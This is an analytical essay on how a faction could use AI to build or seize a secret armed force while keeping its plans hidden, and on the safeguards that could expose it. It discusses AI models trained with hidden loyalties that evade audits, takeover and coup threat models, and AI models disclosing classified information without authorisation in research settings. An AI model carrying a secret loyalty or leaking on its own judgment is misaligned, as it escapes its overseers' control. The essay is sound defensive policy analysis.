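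On 30 January 2026, four weeks before the war, the Chinese newspaper Global Times published detailed pictures of American aircraft and ships gathering in the Middle East. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) recounts that they came from MizarVision, a Chinese company that uses AI to analyse satellite images. The US government could not use an American licence to stop the company. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, for providing images to Iran. Such sanctions usually prevent American companies from doing business with a firm, but anyone can still look at what it publishes.

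MizarVision, a Chinese company, can publish satellite images that embarrass Washington because it answers to Beijing, but Beijing presumably would not let it expose the silos at Yumen. It is therefore a useful substitute for Planet when the United States or an American ally is behind the buildup. Analysts would still need Western companies to detect a buildup in China or in the army of a government that China supports. MizarVision's images also raise the problem of the hostile informant, since the company could leave out whatever contradicted the Chinese government's story.

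Reporters can check a picture more easily than an anonymous accusation. During the blackout, Iran released satellite images of damage to American bases. The Washington Post compared them with older pictures from Planet and newer, less detailed ones from Copernicus, Europe's public satellite programme, and the comparison supported the Iranian images. The Post identified 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, many more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. In the older Planet pictures, it also found ten damaged structures that the Iranian images did not show.

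European suppliers filled some of the other gaps. Bellingcat mapped damage with Copernicus radar data, and several newsrooms bought sharper images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Airbus would not tell Breaking Defense whether it was delaying its images or reducing their detail. The free Copernicus images show nothing much smaller than ten metres across, so they can reveal a hangar or a burning oil depot but not a drone.

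Emily Tripp, director of the monitoring group Airwars, worries that investigators now need expensive satellite pictures to convince powerful people. Someone who saw a secret force inside a warehouse would have no such pictures, but might have a document, a recording or a colleague who could confirm the story. Montesinos's bookkeeper, for example, had a tape.

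## How AI-directed force changes the number of people who can reveal it

Montesinos's bookkeeper, the former director of Phoebus and the drillers at Cachimbo each did work that a secret programme needed. If AI systems had done that work instead, fewer people would have had anything to reveal.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that human helpers have always limited what a leader can do. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and some of them may refuse an illegal order or tell an outsider about it. In 1973 senior American officials resigned rather than carry out President Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and soldiers have often refused to join coups. An AI workforce trained to obey one person could do the same jobs without refusing illegal orders or reporting them.

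A faction might not need a large force. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, because other troops did not intervene. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. He thought 10 percent of an automated army might be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

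Davidson and colleagues say that building a substantial armed force today takes so many people and so much time that secrecy is "virtually impossible". That is probably too strong, since the Black Reichswehr lasted about two years with tens of thousands of men. Thousands of participants make a secret hard to keep, but most of them, and the people they tell, may approve of the buildup.

They think advanced AI could let a head of state or a general misuse procurement rules to build a personal guard. An executive whose company dominated AI could openly build factories and robots for ordinary business, then switch them to making weapons when the government tried to break the company up. They consider it riskier and less plausible for an executive to build an army in secret from the start. In the factory scenario, inspectors could see nearly everything and find nothing illegal until the last step.

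The argument dates from April 2025 and depends on AI far more advanced than any that existed then. It assumes systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

### Staff work before soldiers

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how the US armed forces were using AI by mid-2026. AI models were running on classified networks. More than 1.3 million people were using GenAI.mil, the defence department's AI platform, and could build AI agents to work with sensitive unclassified data. Agencies used AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and look for weaknesses in computer networks. According to press reports, AI was also helping to identify and rank targets in live operations.

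Most of this is work for analysts, planners and clerks. A faction with the same tools would still need people to arm, fuel, guard and repair its weapons. But office staff are often the best-informed witnesses. A warehouse guard may know only that he must keep people out, while the officer who wrote the plan knows what the warehouse is for. In Seoul, the officers who came to suspect the defence minister's motives worked at headquarters. AI may therefore replace the people who understand a secret programme before it replaces those who carry it out.

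### A formula for leaks

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) offers a way to estimate how the number of people who know a secret affects its chance of being revealed. Grimes used it to argue that some popular conspiracy theories would require an implausible amount of secrecy. For example, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would almost certainly have come out within four years.

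Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a chance p of giving it away in any one year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does so in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks happen at random moments. The chance of exposure within t years is then:

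L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme, after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. A whistleblower exposed the FBI's use of unreliable forensic methods after six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He also counted everyone who could possibly have known, including all 30,000 NSA employees for PRISM, which lowers the estimate of p.

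PRISM gave the lowest value, 4.09 in a million per person per year, and Tuskegee gave almost the same. The FBI case gave a value about 60 times higher. The table applies the formula to groups of four sizes.

| People who know | Five years, lowest p | Five years, highest p | Six months, lowest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 53% | 99% | 7.3% |
| 4,000 | 7.8% | 96% | 0.8% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 37% | 0.08% |
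| 40 | 0.08% | 4.8% | 0.008% |

When the chance of exposure is small, it is roughly N × p × t. Cutting either the number of people or the time to a tenth therefore cuts the risk to about a tenth. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to reduce both, because it could finish years of weapons research in months. At the lowest p, a faction that went from 40,000 people over five years to 400 people over six months would reduce its risk from 53 percent to 0.08 percent.

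### Mistakes in the model

Three days after the paper came out, nmrqip pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), that the formula fails when the number of people changes. Grimes had put the number at the end of the period into an equation that needs a constant number. His *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with an integral that adds up the risk from each moment, and he used the corrected version again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The mistake does not affect his main results or the table above, because they assume constant numbers.

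The correction would matter for a faction that automated gradually. Suppose 40,000 people work on a secret force for one year and 400 continue for another four. The original formula would use only the final 400 and put the risk at 0.8 percent. The corrected formula gives about 15 percent, nearly all of it from the first year. Even that may be too low, because the 39,600 who left may still remember what they saw. If they remain as likely to talk as before, the risk is back to 53 percent. AI would therefore protect a faction much better by making the extra people unnecessary from the start than by replacing them after they had learned the secret.

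Oddly, the formula also caps the average number of leaks at one a year, however many people know. This makes little difference for groups of these sizes. If each person's risk simply added to the total, the figure for 40,000 people would be 56 percent instead of 53.

Martin Robbins, who joined the discussion that nmrqip had started, made the more serious objection that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one result was more than 50 times the others. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. Robbins is right that the percentages are not very reliable. For 400 people over five years, the chance of exposure could be 0.8 percent or 37 percent, depending on which scandal the faction resembles. The comparison between large and small groups is more reliable, because a smaller group is less likely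 to be exposed at any value of p, as long as its members are no more likely to talk.

### Forty workers and a hole in the ground

The shaft at Cachimbo is a useful test of Grimes's formula because up to 40 people worked there at a time and Folha reported it about five years after surveying began. The formula depends on p, the chance that any one person talks in a given year. For 40 people over five years, it gives a 0.08 percent chance of exposure with Grimes's lowest p and 4.8 percent with his highest. An even chance of exposure would have required about 36,000 people at the lowest p. With only 40 people, it would have required a p of about 1 in 270, roughly 900 times the lowest.

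More than forty people certainly knew something, since surveyors, company directors, air force officers and the people who imported the drilling column did too. But even if 400 people had known, the chance of exposure would have been only 0.8 percent.

The people around this project were probably much more likely to talk than Grimes's figure suggests. Selection could also explain the gap, since many similar projects may have stayed secret. But at a risk of 0.08 percent, about 1,200 such projects would have to exist for every one exposed, which is hard to believe of something as rare as a shaft suitable for a nuclear test.

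Grimes counts people who know a secret and are trying to keep it, but people outside that group can also expose it. The drillers at Cachimbo did not know what the shaft was for, and the man who passed the story on had no part in the project. Contractors have less reason than officers to protect a programme, and they know their trade well enough to recognise a strange job. They can also fall out with the customer over money, as Junkers did with the Reichswehr.

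The number of outsiders a faction has to hire may therefore matter more than the total number of people involved. Forty contractors could be more likely to expose it than 400 loyal officers. AI could have chosen the site at Cachimbo and drawn up the plans, but without capable robots somebody would still have had to run the drill.

Grimes also leaves out discoveries by outsiders. The contra supply flights had 25 salaried employees. Under his lowest estimate of each person's yearly chance of leaking, the chance that any of them would leak in a year was 0.01 percent. Nicaraguan soldiers exposed the flights without a leak by shooting down one of the planes.

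### Why some insiders talk and others don't

The rate at which people give away secrets varies with their circumstances. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if betraying it does the defector little harm and brings large rewards. Capturing oversight bodies increases the harm a defector can expect. It also reduces the reward for anyone who mainly wants to stop the programme, since a complaint may achieve nothing. An estimate of the leak rate, p, taken from PRISM, where Snowden could give documents to a free press, may be much too high for a country where the faction controls newspapers and prosecutors.

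A faction that needs only 40 people can also choose them more carefully than one that needs 40,000. It can pick old friends, pay them well, and make each of them commit a crime early so that confessing becomes dangerous. If these measures make each person a tenth as likely to talk as the average member of a large force, they reduce the risk by another factor of ten, beyond the reduction from having fewer people.

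However, each member of a small group probably knows more, because it is harder to divide the work among separate teams, as Brazil's planners did, with only a few people. One defector from a group of 40 might be able to explain the whole plan and supply documents to prove it. A faction could use AI to give each person only the information they need, but somebody would still have to know the purpose.

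The risk of a leak also changes with events, often for everyone at once. A failed operation, an unpaid bill or an upcoming trial can make several people reconsider their silence in the same week. Grimes's formula leaves this out because it assumes that leaks are independent and p is constant. He acknowledged that p probably varies with how committed people are, and that estimates of p based on exposed secrets may be too high. He thought his generous counts of how many people knew more than made up for this. That is plausible for a large bureaucracy, but much less so for a handful of friends from the same school.

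### Workers that cannot go home

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal essay about how an AI company might conceal very rapid progress, argues that AI systems could keep secrets better than people. It illustrates this with an imagined secret weapons project in North Korea. The staff cannot leave for years, take frequent lie-detector tests, and suspect that the news they receive is fake. Guards monitor their conversations and read whatever they write.

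A company that owns an AI system can store everything the system reads and writes, run it on computers with no outside connection, and erase its memory after each task. Most of this would cost little. Few organisations could afford to treat human researchers this way, or persuade good ones to stay if they did. The company could also use AI to search its remaining employees' computers for signs that someone was about to reveal the work, and to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive projects.

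The essay accepts that a secret project would still be partly visible. It would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity, foreign spies would probably take an interest, and the company would have to raise money from investors. But from outside, a data centre serving customers looks much like one running a secret project, and most of the construction could be finished before the secret work began.

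An armed faction would have more to hide than a software company because it would have to obtain motors, batteries, explosives and chips, connect a factory to the grid, and move finished weapons by road. Each step could involve suppliers, electricians or drivers with no obligation to the faction, like the drillers at Cachimbo. AI that only does office work would replace almost none of these people.

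These people might not recognise what they saw. A battery maker cannot tell whether a drone will spray crops or carry a grenade, and an AI system could spread the orders over dozens of front companies, each with believable paperwork. A thousand ordinary parts attract less attention than an unusual object like the shaft at Cachimbo. Suppliers are therefore a better safeguard against a faction that needs specialised weapons than against one that can use modified commercial drones.

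Davidson and colleagues expect robots eventually to do the physical work as well, so that weapons could be designed and produced without human involvement. Somebody would still have to build the first robots and the factories that made them. If a company did that openly for ordinary customers, thousands of suppliers could know about the factories without having anything illegal to report.

### A loyalty hidden inside a lawful army

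A faction might avoid suppliers altogether by taking over weapons the state has already bought. If the AI controlling those weapons were secretly loyal to the faction, the faction would need to hide only how they would behave. An auditor could find the right number of drones in the right depot, with correct invoices, and have no reason to look further.

Davidson and colleagues think that an executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to gain secret control of military AI. Once he had AI systems that obeyed him and had taken over his researchers' work, he could tell them to train the next generation to serve him secretly. That generation would help to build the one after it, and eventually the models that the armed forces used. No other human would have to know, so a leak would be unlikely even if anyone who learned of such a plan would very probably reveal it.

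Testing an AI might reveal a secret loyalty that no person could, but black-box tests mostly missed a planted loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). The tests did only somewhat better when the auditors knew whom the loyalty served.

Davidson sees serious obstacles to concealment. He told AXRP that the training data might survive, and that an employee or customer might run a test the executive had not expected. If someone had kept a copy of the model, a better test could expose it five years later, so a careful executive would have to worry about methods that nobody had invented yet.

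He also doubted that one loyal model could easily take control of an army. Weapons would probably run on hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways. The model would have to plant a reliable means of control in many of them while contractors' engineers or other AI systems reviewed the designs. Armed forces already look for foreign sabotage, and the same methods might uncover a domestic plot.

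A president may not need a secret loyalty. Davidson pointed out that a head of state could openly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and argue that this was how a chain of command should work. He thought this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that it would violate the text, whose framers had not considered robot armies. Journalists could report every detail of such a policy, but like Scheidemann, they would be revealing something that the people in power already supported.

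### Could AI systems refuse or report?

A faction's AI systems might also restrain it by refusing to take part in a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They argue that military systems should sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal.

They expect this to be difficult. Armed forces have so far used AI that follows instructions and left legal judgments to its human operators. A commander may not want a machine to overrule him during a war, even if he is not planning a coup. AI systems also tend to know less than people about recent events, so a leader could lie to them about who had attacked whom. If he had a copy of the model, he could test thousands of justifications on it until he found one that worked. In South Korea, one believable explanation was enough to persuade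 the human drone commander.

An AI model's refusal may also stop an operation without exposing it. If only the faction sees the refusal, it can retrain the model or buy another. The faction would have more trouble with an officer who refused, because he would remember the order and could describe it to a court years later.

Copies of a model are also less varied than soldiers. Among 10,000 people, a few will probably object to almost any order. Ten thousand copies of one model are likely to respond to the same order in much the same way, so in Grimes's formula they count as closer to one person than to 10,000. This could help a democracy whose developers had trained the model well, since all the copies might refuse an illegal order, but if the training was bad, possibly none would.

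A model that reported an illegal order to an outsider could do more to expose a faction than one that only refused it. In their memo, Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing among the behaviours AI models have shown in research settings, though they caution that models may not behave the same way in real use. They do not regard whistleblowing as a safeguard. They would treat a model's unauthorised disclosure of classified information as a leak, and they recommend continuous monitoring to catch and block such actions.

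A lawful government has good reasons to monitor its AI models and stop them from sending information outside. A model might mistake a military exercise for a coup and send secret plans to a newspaper, or an enemy might trick it into doing so. But in a ministry controlled by a faction, the same monitoring would block a correct warning. Sending reports to an internal office would protect secrets better, but in Seoul in 2024 that office might have been under the control of Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence when martial law was declared.

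The check that a model provides by refusing or reporting is only as independent as the people who control its training. A faction that trains the model itself can remove any tendency to do either. If an outside company trains it, the faction would have to persuade or deceive the company, or change the model after delivery. Davidson and colleagues warn that changes after delivery are hard to prevent, because any further training can weaken the model's original rules and technical staff do such training routinely. The company's own leaders may also be part of the faction.

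AI systems can leave unusually complete records of what people asked them to do. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers log how their own staff use powerful models and review the logs along with each user's role. A single request to find a weakness in a military network may be legitimate, but a pattern of requests over several weeks might show that the person had no good reason to make it.

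Logs of the instructions given to an AI system could contain the evidence of purpose that satellite pictures and phone records lacked. An officer can explain a plan to a colleague in person and leave no record, but he has to give an AI system instructions in some form. But investigators read North's computer messages and Yeo's notes only after the supply network and martial law had collapsed. A faction that ran its own AI on its own computers could decide how long to keep the logs and who could read them.

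## Safeguards that do not depend on a single government body

The logs of a military AI system are of little use if one ministry can delete them. Most proposals for guarding against an AI-directed force therefore divide responsibility for tests, inspections and complaints among bodies that answer to different people. From 2007 to 2019, Guatemala went further than most countries have by letting a commission led by a foreign jurist investigate its army, police and politicians.

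### The commission in Guatemala

When Guatemala's 36-year civil war ended in 1996, the government promised to dismantle clandestine groups run by current or former members of the army, police and intelligence services. International Crisis Group's *Crutch to Catalyst?* (2016) describes how these groups kept operating inside the state. In December 2006, under pressure from civil society, the government agreed to an International Commission against Impunity, known by its Spanish initials, CICIG.

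Guatemala's agreement with the United Nations (2006) let the commission enter any state building, civilian or military, without notice, within the limits of the constitution. Officials had to hand over documents on request. The UN secretary-general appointed the commissioner, foreign donors paid the costs, and the international staff had immunity from arrest.

The commission could not prosecute anyone, and it could not carry out raids, arrests or wiretaps by itself, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2019) from WOLA, a Washington human rights group that supported the commission. It depended on Guatemalan prosecutors, whose cases it could join with a judge's approval. So it could work around a corrupt police chief, but it needed an honest attorney general.

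One of the commission's early successes was clearing President Álvaro Colom of murder. In 2009 gunmen killed a lawyer, Rodrigo Rosenberg, who had left a video blaming Colom for his death. Protests threatened to bring down the government. The commission used phone records and security-camera footage to show that Rosenberg had planned his own killing. Few Guatemalans would have believed Colom's own officials if they had reached the same conclusion.

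In 2015 the International Commission Against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) helped to bring down President Otto Pérez Molina, a retired general who had once run military intelligence. He had said he would not renew the commission's mandate, even though the US vice president, Joe Biden, was using American aid as leverage, according to COHA's *Corruption, Impunity, and the International Commission Against Impunity in Guatemala*. On 16 April, after an eight-month investigation, prosecutors revealed a scheme to defraud the customs service, as International Crisis Group recounts. A week later Pérez Molina asked for the extension. The investigations brought him down within months, according to AS/COA's *What Is the CICIG?*, though he denied any crime.

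By the time it closed, the commission had helped file more than 120 cases, and its joint investigations had led to over 400 convictions. International Crisis Group's *Curtain Falls on Guatemala’s International Commission against Impunity* (2019) credits it with helping to prevent more than 4,500 homicides between 2007 and 2017. During the commission's first seven years, Guatemala's homicide rate fell by an average of 5 percent a year, while the rates of its neighbours and regional peers rose by 1 percent. Other changes in Guatemala may explain part of that difference. Some of the commission's prominent cases failed. It helped imprison Alejandro Giammattei, a former head of the prisons, over the killing of seven inmates, but the courts considered him innocent by the time he won the presidency in 2019.

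The commission's record is better evidence about hidden money than about hidden forces. By then the clandestine groups had turned from eliminating political opponents to enriching themselves, so the commission's best-known case concerned customs duties. But it also helped bring charges against a former minister and other security chiefs over extrajudicial executions.

### How a president closed it

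Jimmy Morales, a television comedian, won the presidency in 2015 on public anger about corruption and at first promised to extend the commission's mandate. In 2017 the commission and the attorney general began investigating him over illegal campaign money and his son and brother over fraud. A court later acquitted both relatives. In August 2017 Morales declared the commissioner, the Colombian jurist Iván Velásquez, unwelcome in the country. In January 2019 his government gave the UN 24 hours' notice that it was ending the agreement.

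PBI USA's *Constitutional crisis escalates in Guatemala* (2019) reports that Morales accused the commission of breaking Guatemalan law and international agreements and of endangering public order. His foreign minister, Sandra Jovel, told reporters that the UN had sacrificed the commission's legitimacy to keep one man in his job, according to El Universal. Their motives were open to doubt, but a Guatemalan could also have objected in good faith to a powerful foreign investigator whom voters could not remove.

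The UN Secretary-General rejected Guatemala's termination notice and told the government to meet its obligations until the mandate ended in September (United Nations, *Secretary-General Concerned by Guatemala's Intention to Terminate Agreement*). CICIG (2019) said it would continue its work because the Constitutional Court had suspended the termination on 9 January. The government did not comply with the court's ruling.

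The agreement allowed the UN to withdraw if Guatemala failed to cooperate, but gave Guatemala no right to leave early. However, it left disputes to negotiation, so the UN had no outside court to turn to. It also lasted only two years at a time, and both sides had to agree in writing to extend it. Morales could therefore end the commission lawfully by refusing to extend the agreement, which had eight months left.

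Congress and the United States could have stopped Morales. Congress refused three times to lift his immunity, and about one in five of its members were under investigation. The United States was the commission's main donor, having given about $44.5 million. It chose not to push back after Guatemalan politicians and businessmen had lobbied in Washington and Morales had moved Guatemala's embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. IBI Consultants points out that the commission also relied on offices, security and local partners provided by the institutions it was investigating. At one point, the government withdrew experienced police investigators who had worked with the commission.

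A similar body would be harder to close if its mandate continued until the legislature voted to end it, if an international court settled disputes, and if it kept copies of its evidence abroad. A president could still use soldiers to close it, but he would have to do so in public.

### Several suppliers and several commanders

Davidson and colleagues want governments to build military AI with systems from several independent companies. One company's models could check another's designs and monitor its deployed systems, and no single executive could plant a secret loyalty in the whole force.

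Splitting the supply also creates a risk. Suppose each company's systems have a 5 percent chance of carrying a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With a single supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 5 percent. With three, that chance falls to about 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to 14 percent. Control of a third of the force would be dangerous, since Davidson thought a tenth might be enough for a coup. Several suppliers therefore help only if the honest companies' systems can detect the disloyal ones and have the authority to act. The honest systems also need to be about as capable as the disloyal ones, since a company far ahead of its rivals could hide a loyalty they did not know how to find.

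A captured regulator or intelligence service would struggle to corrupt three companies at once. A head of government might find it easier, because he is the customer of all three and could ask each for the same obedience. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want to divide command, either by passing orders through several officials or by requiring approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. A law requiring several approvals would preserve the obstacle that slowed South Korea's defence minister, even when the machines no longer needed officers to pass on orders.

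### Who tells the machine what the law is?

A developer that wanted its AI systems to put the law above any individual leader would write that rule into the model specification, a document describing how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. The developer could also include the rule in its contracts with the government, which the government cannot change on its own.

Davidson and colleagues admit it isn't clear how a model should interpret the law when people make contradictory claims about it. If an AI system had been running the contra supply flights in late 1985 and had asked whether they were legal, Oliver North could have shown it the Intelligence Oversight Board's opinion clearing the National Security Council staff. In Germany in 1931, the highest court would have told a model that revealing the army's illegal aviation work was a crime.

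If an AI model defers to official interpretations of the law, a faction can control the model by controlling whoever issues them. But a model that relies on its own reading of the law might halt a lawful operation in wartime. One compromise would be for the model to accept ordinary legal advice for most work, but refuse orders to act against a parliament, a court or an election unless more than one branch of government confirmed them.

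Public rules would make government AI models harder to tamper with quietly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the US government write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models, with a public process for changing the specification and an audit whenever anyone removes a guarantee. The proposal is meant to reassure foreign rivals, but the same process could also protect US citizens. A president who wanted to remove a model's legal limits would have to announce the change or conceal it, and concealing it would give a technician something specific to report.

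### Somewhere to report

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to protect dissenters in a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. She proposes a channel that must resolve complaints as well as receive them, with a representative who speaks for complainants so they can stay anonymous. She also wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the power to block major decisions, such as training a new model.

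For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to rush warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write one, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could send it on. A faction that controlled the NSA could therefore have blocked every CRITIC warning.

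Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing information about powerful AI systems with officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies outside the AI company, and creating secure channels for whistleblowers. An officer who distrusted the defence ministry could then take a complaint to the opposition. This could work even if a faction controlled the regulator, the intelligence service and the presidency, provided the opposition still had some power.

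The faction might find out who the whistleblowers are, and a ban on retaliation helps only those who stay free long enough to reach an honest court. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would put them out of the faction's reach.

He also suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret army would not usually bring in a fine, so the reward would need its own fund, preferably one the defence ministry could not cancel.

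### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed his company to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

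Davidson and colleagues think auditors looking for a secret loyalty need to examine a model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the record of changes to that code. They also propose taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as its training ends, which would be a short code calculated from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If several institutions kept the fingerprint, any of them with access to the model could recalculate it later and see whether somebody had altered the weights. But a matching fingerprint cannot show that the model had no secret loyalty when training ended, and every legitimate update changes the fingerprint.

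Executives can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and they are also best placed to plant a secret loyalty. A law would be firmer, but if the regulator chose the evaluators, a faction that captured the regulator could choose them. Brazil's nuclear regulator had experts with access to the secret programme, but those experts were themselves working on the programme.

Armed forces may also retrain a model after delivery, on classified networks that require a security clearance. An intelligence service controlled by such a faction could keep out an inconvenient evaluator by denying them clearance. Giving a court or legislative committee the power to overrule these denials would help.

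### Finding a covert project

Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks how governments could verify an international ban on advanced AI research. He lists 28 measures, eight of which concern covert projects:

- secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers
- spying on known suspects
- spying to identify unknown ones
- interviews with researchers and officials
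- international search warrants and inspections
- public statements by leaders that taking part is a serious offence
- lie detectors
- sting operations

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best. But he is mainly concerned with governments that cheat on a treaty, and several of his measures could help a faction that had captured its own government. The faction could use lie detectors and sting operations to find officers who might report it. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but in a captured state the faction would then oversee them. He warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression.

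International inspections would be harder for a faction to control. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. A government consents when it joins the treaty, so it cannot end inspections by letting a two-year mandate expire, as Guatemala did. But no country has ever demanded one. To do so, a government would have to accuse another state openly and know which site to name.

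Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites a study of two leading AI models, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind them with less computing power than eight advanced chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A faction that only wanted to retrain an existing model to obey it might also need relatively few chips. Investigators can still look for human experts as well, but Scher expects that to change if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

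### What Congress can see now

The US Defense Department protects its most sensitive weapons and operations in special access programmes. Patell and Guest explain that the defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes. The secretary then has to inform only the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff members of each defence and intelligence committee.

The president must normally notify the intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving covert action abroad. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. He can extend that restriction after 180 days. He can also give no prior notice if he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. The Reagan administration relied on the same phrase to keep the Iran arms sales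 from Congress.

Limited notice protects agents and weapons from leaks. It always includes senior members of both parties, so a faction within one party cannot choose everyone who is notified. But those members may be unable to do much. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the NSA's secret surveillance programme because he was not free to consult staff or lawyers. He kept a copy in a safe, and the public learned about the programme from a newspaper two years later.

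Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. They propose barring the defence secretary from waiving normal reports on weapons derived from AI. They also point out that an unpassed 2014 war powers bill defined a significant conflict partly as one "involving members of the armed forces" for more than a week, so a quick attack by machines might not have counted.

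Inspectors general can examine departments for Congress, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Donald Trump removed about 17 by email, including the Defense Department's. The White House cited changing priorities, and Trump said such dismissals were common and some inspectors had not been doing their jobs. In 1981 Ronald Reagan had also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited, although he later rehired some. Critics replied that Congress had since required 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and that Trump had provided neither. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked Trump for an explanation.

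Eight of the inspectors sued, and the administration argued that the Constitution allowed the president to remove them. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. On her reasoning, the law can make a president explain a removal to Congress beforehand but cannot prevent it.

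In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The choice has a practical rationale, since the director can already see secret reports on foreign AI programmes and coordinate the agencies that write them. But the president can dismiss him at will. If the new body became the main place for AI companies to report dangerous capabilities, a president who wanted to misuse those capabilities would control both the reports and the agencies best placed to notice the misuse.

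### More readers, more spies

Every additional overseer is another person whom a foreign service could recruit or hack. Suppose that each person who can read the files of a secret programme has a 20 percent chance of recognising and reporting something illegal in a given year, and a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the files to a foreign service. If they act independently, the chances for groups of three sizes are:

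| People with access | At least one reports the programme | At least one exposes it to foreign spies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 83% | 4% |
| 40 | More than 99.9% | 18% |

The percentages for each person are invented, but the pattern holds for many other values. The first few readers provide most of the protection, while the risk of espionage grows almost in proportion to the number of readers. The readers' independence also matters. Eight officials who owe their careers to one minister may be no more likely to report him than one official would be, but a foreign intelligence service still has eight people it could try to recruit. A government therefore does best with a few readers from different institutions and parties.

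Restricting secrets to the intelligence services would not keep them safe from spies, because the services may themselves contain spies. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who sold some of America's most damaging secrets to Moscow, both worked in counterintelligence, Ames at the CIA and Hanssen at the FBI. Their access helps to explain the damage, so the two cases do not show that intelligence officers are more likely than legislators to betray their country.

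Davidson and colleagues also seek a compromise, in which military AI capabilities are not shared widely but several government bodies oversee them. They concede that a single national AI project might be easier to protect from foreign thieves, but think it would raise the risk of a coup, because the government and armed forces would depend on one supplier that outsiders could not easily check.

Some oversight can work without revealing much. Scher describes AI systems that would review a laboratory's code and tell inspectors only whether it broke the rules. He warns that somebody could trick the system, that it might be unreliable, and that outsiders would need proof that it had examined the right code. A faction could submit compliant software for review and load different software onto its drones. Software fingerprints could expose the substitution, but an independent inspector would have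 to enter the depot and take them from the drones themselves.
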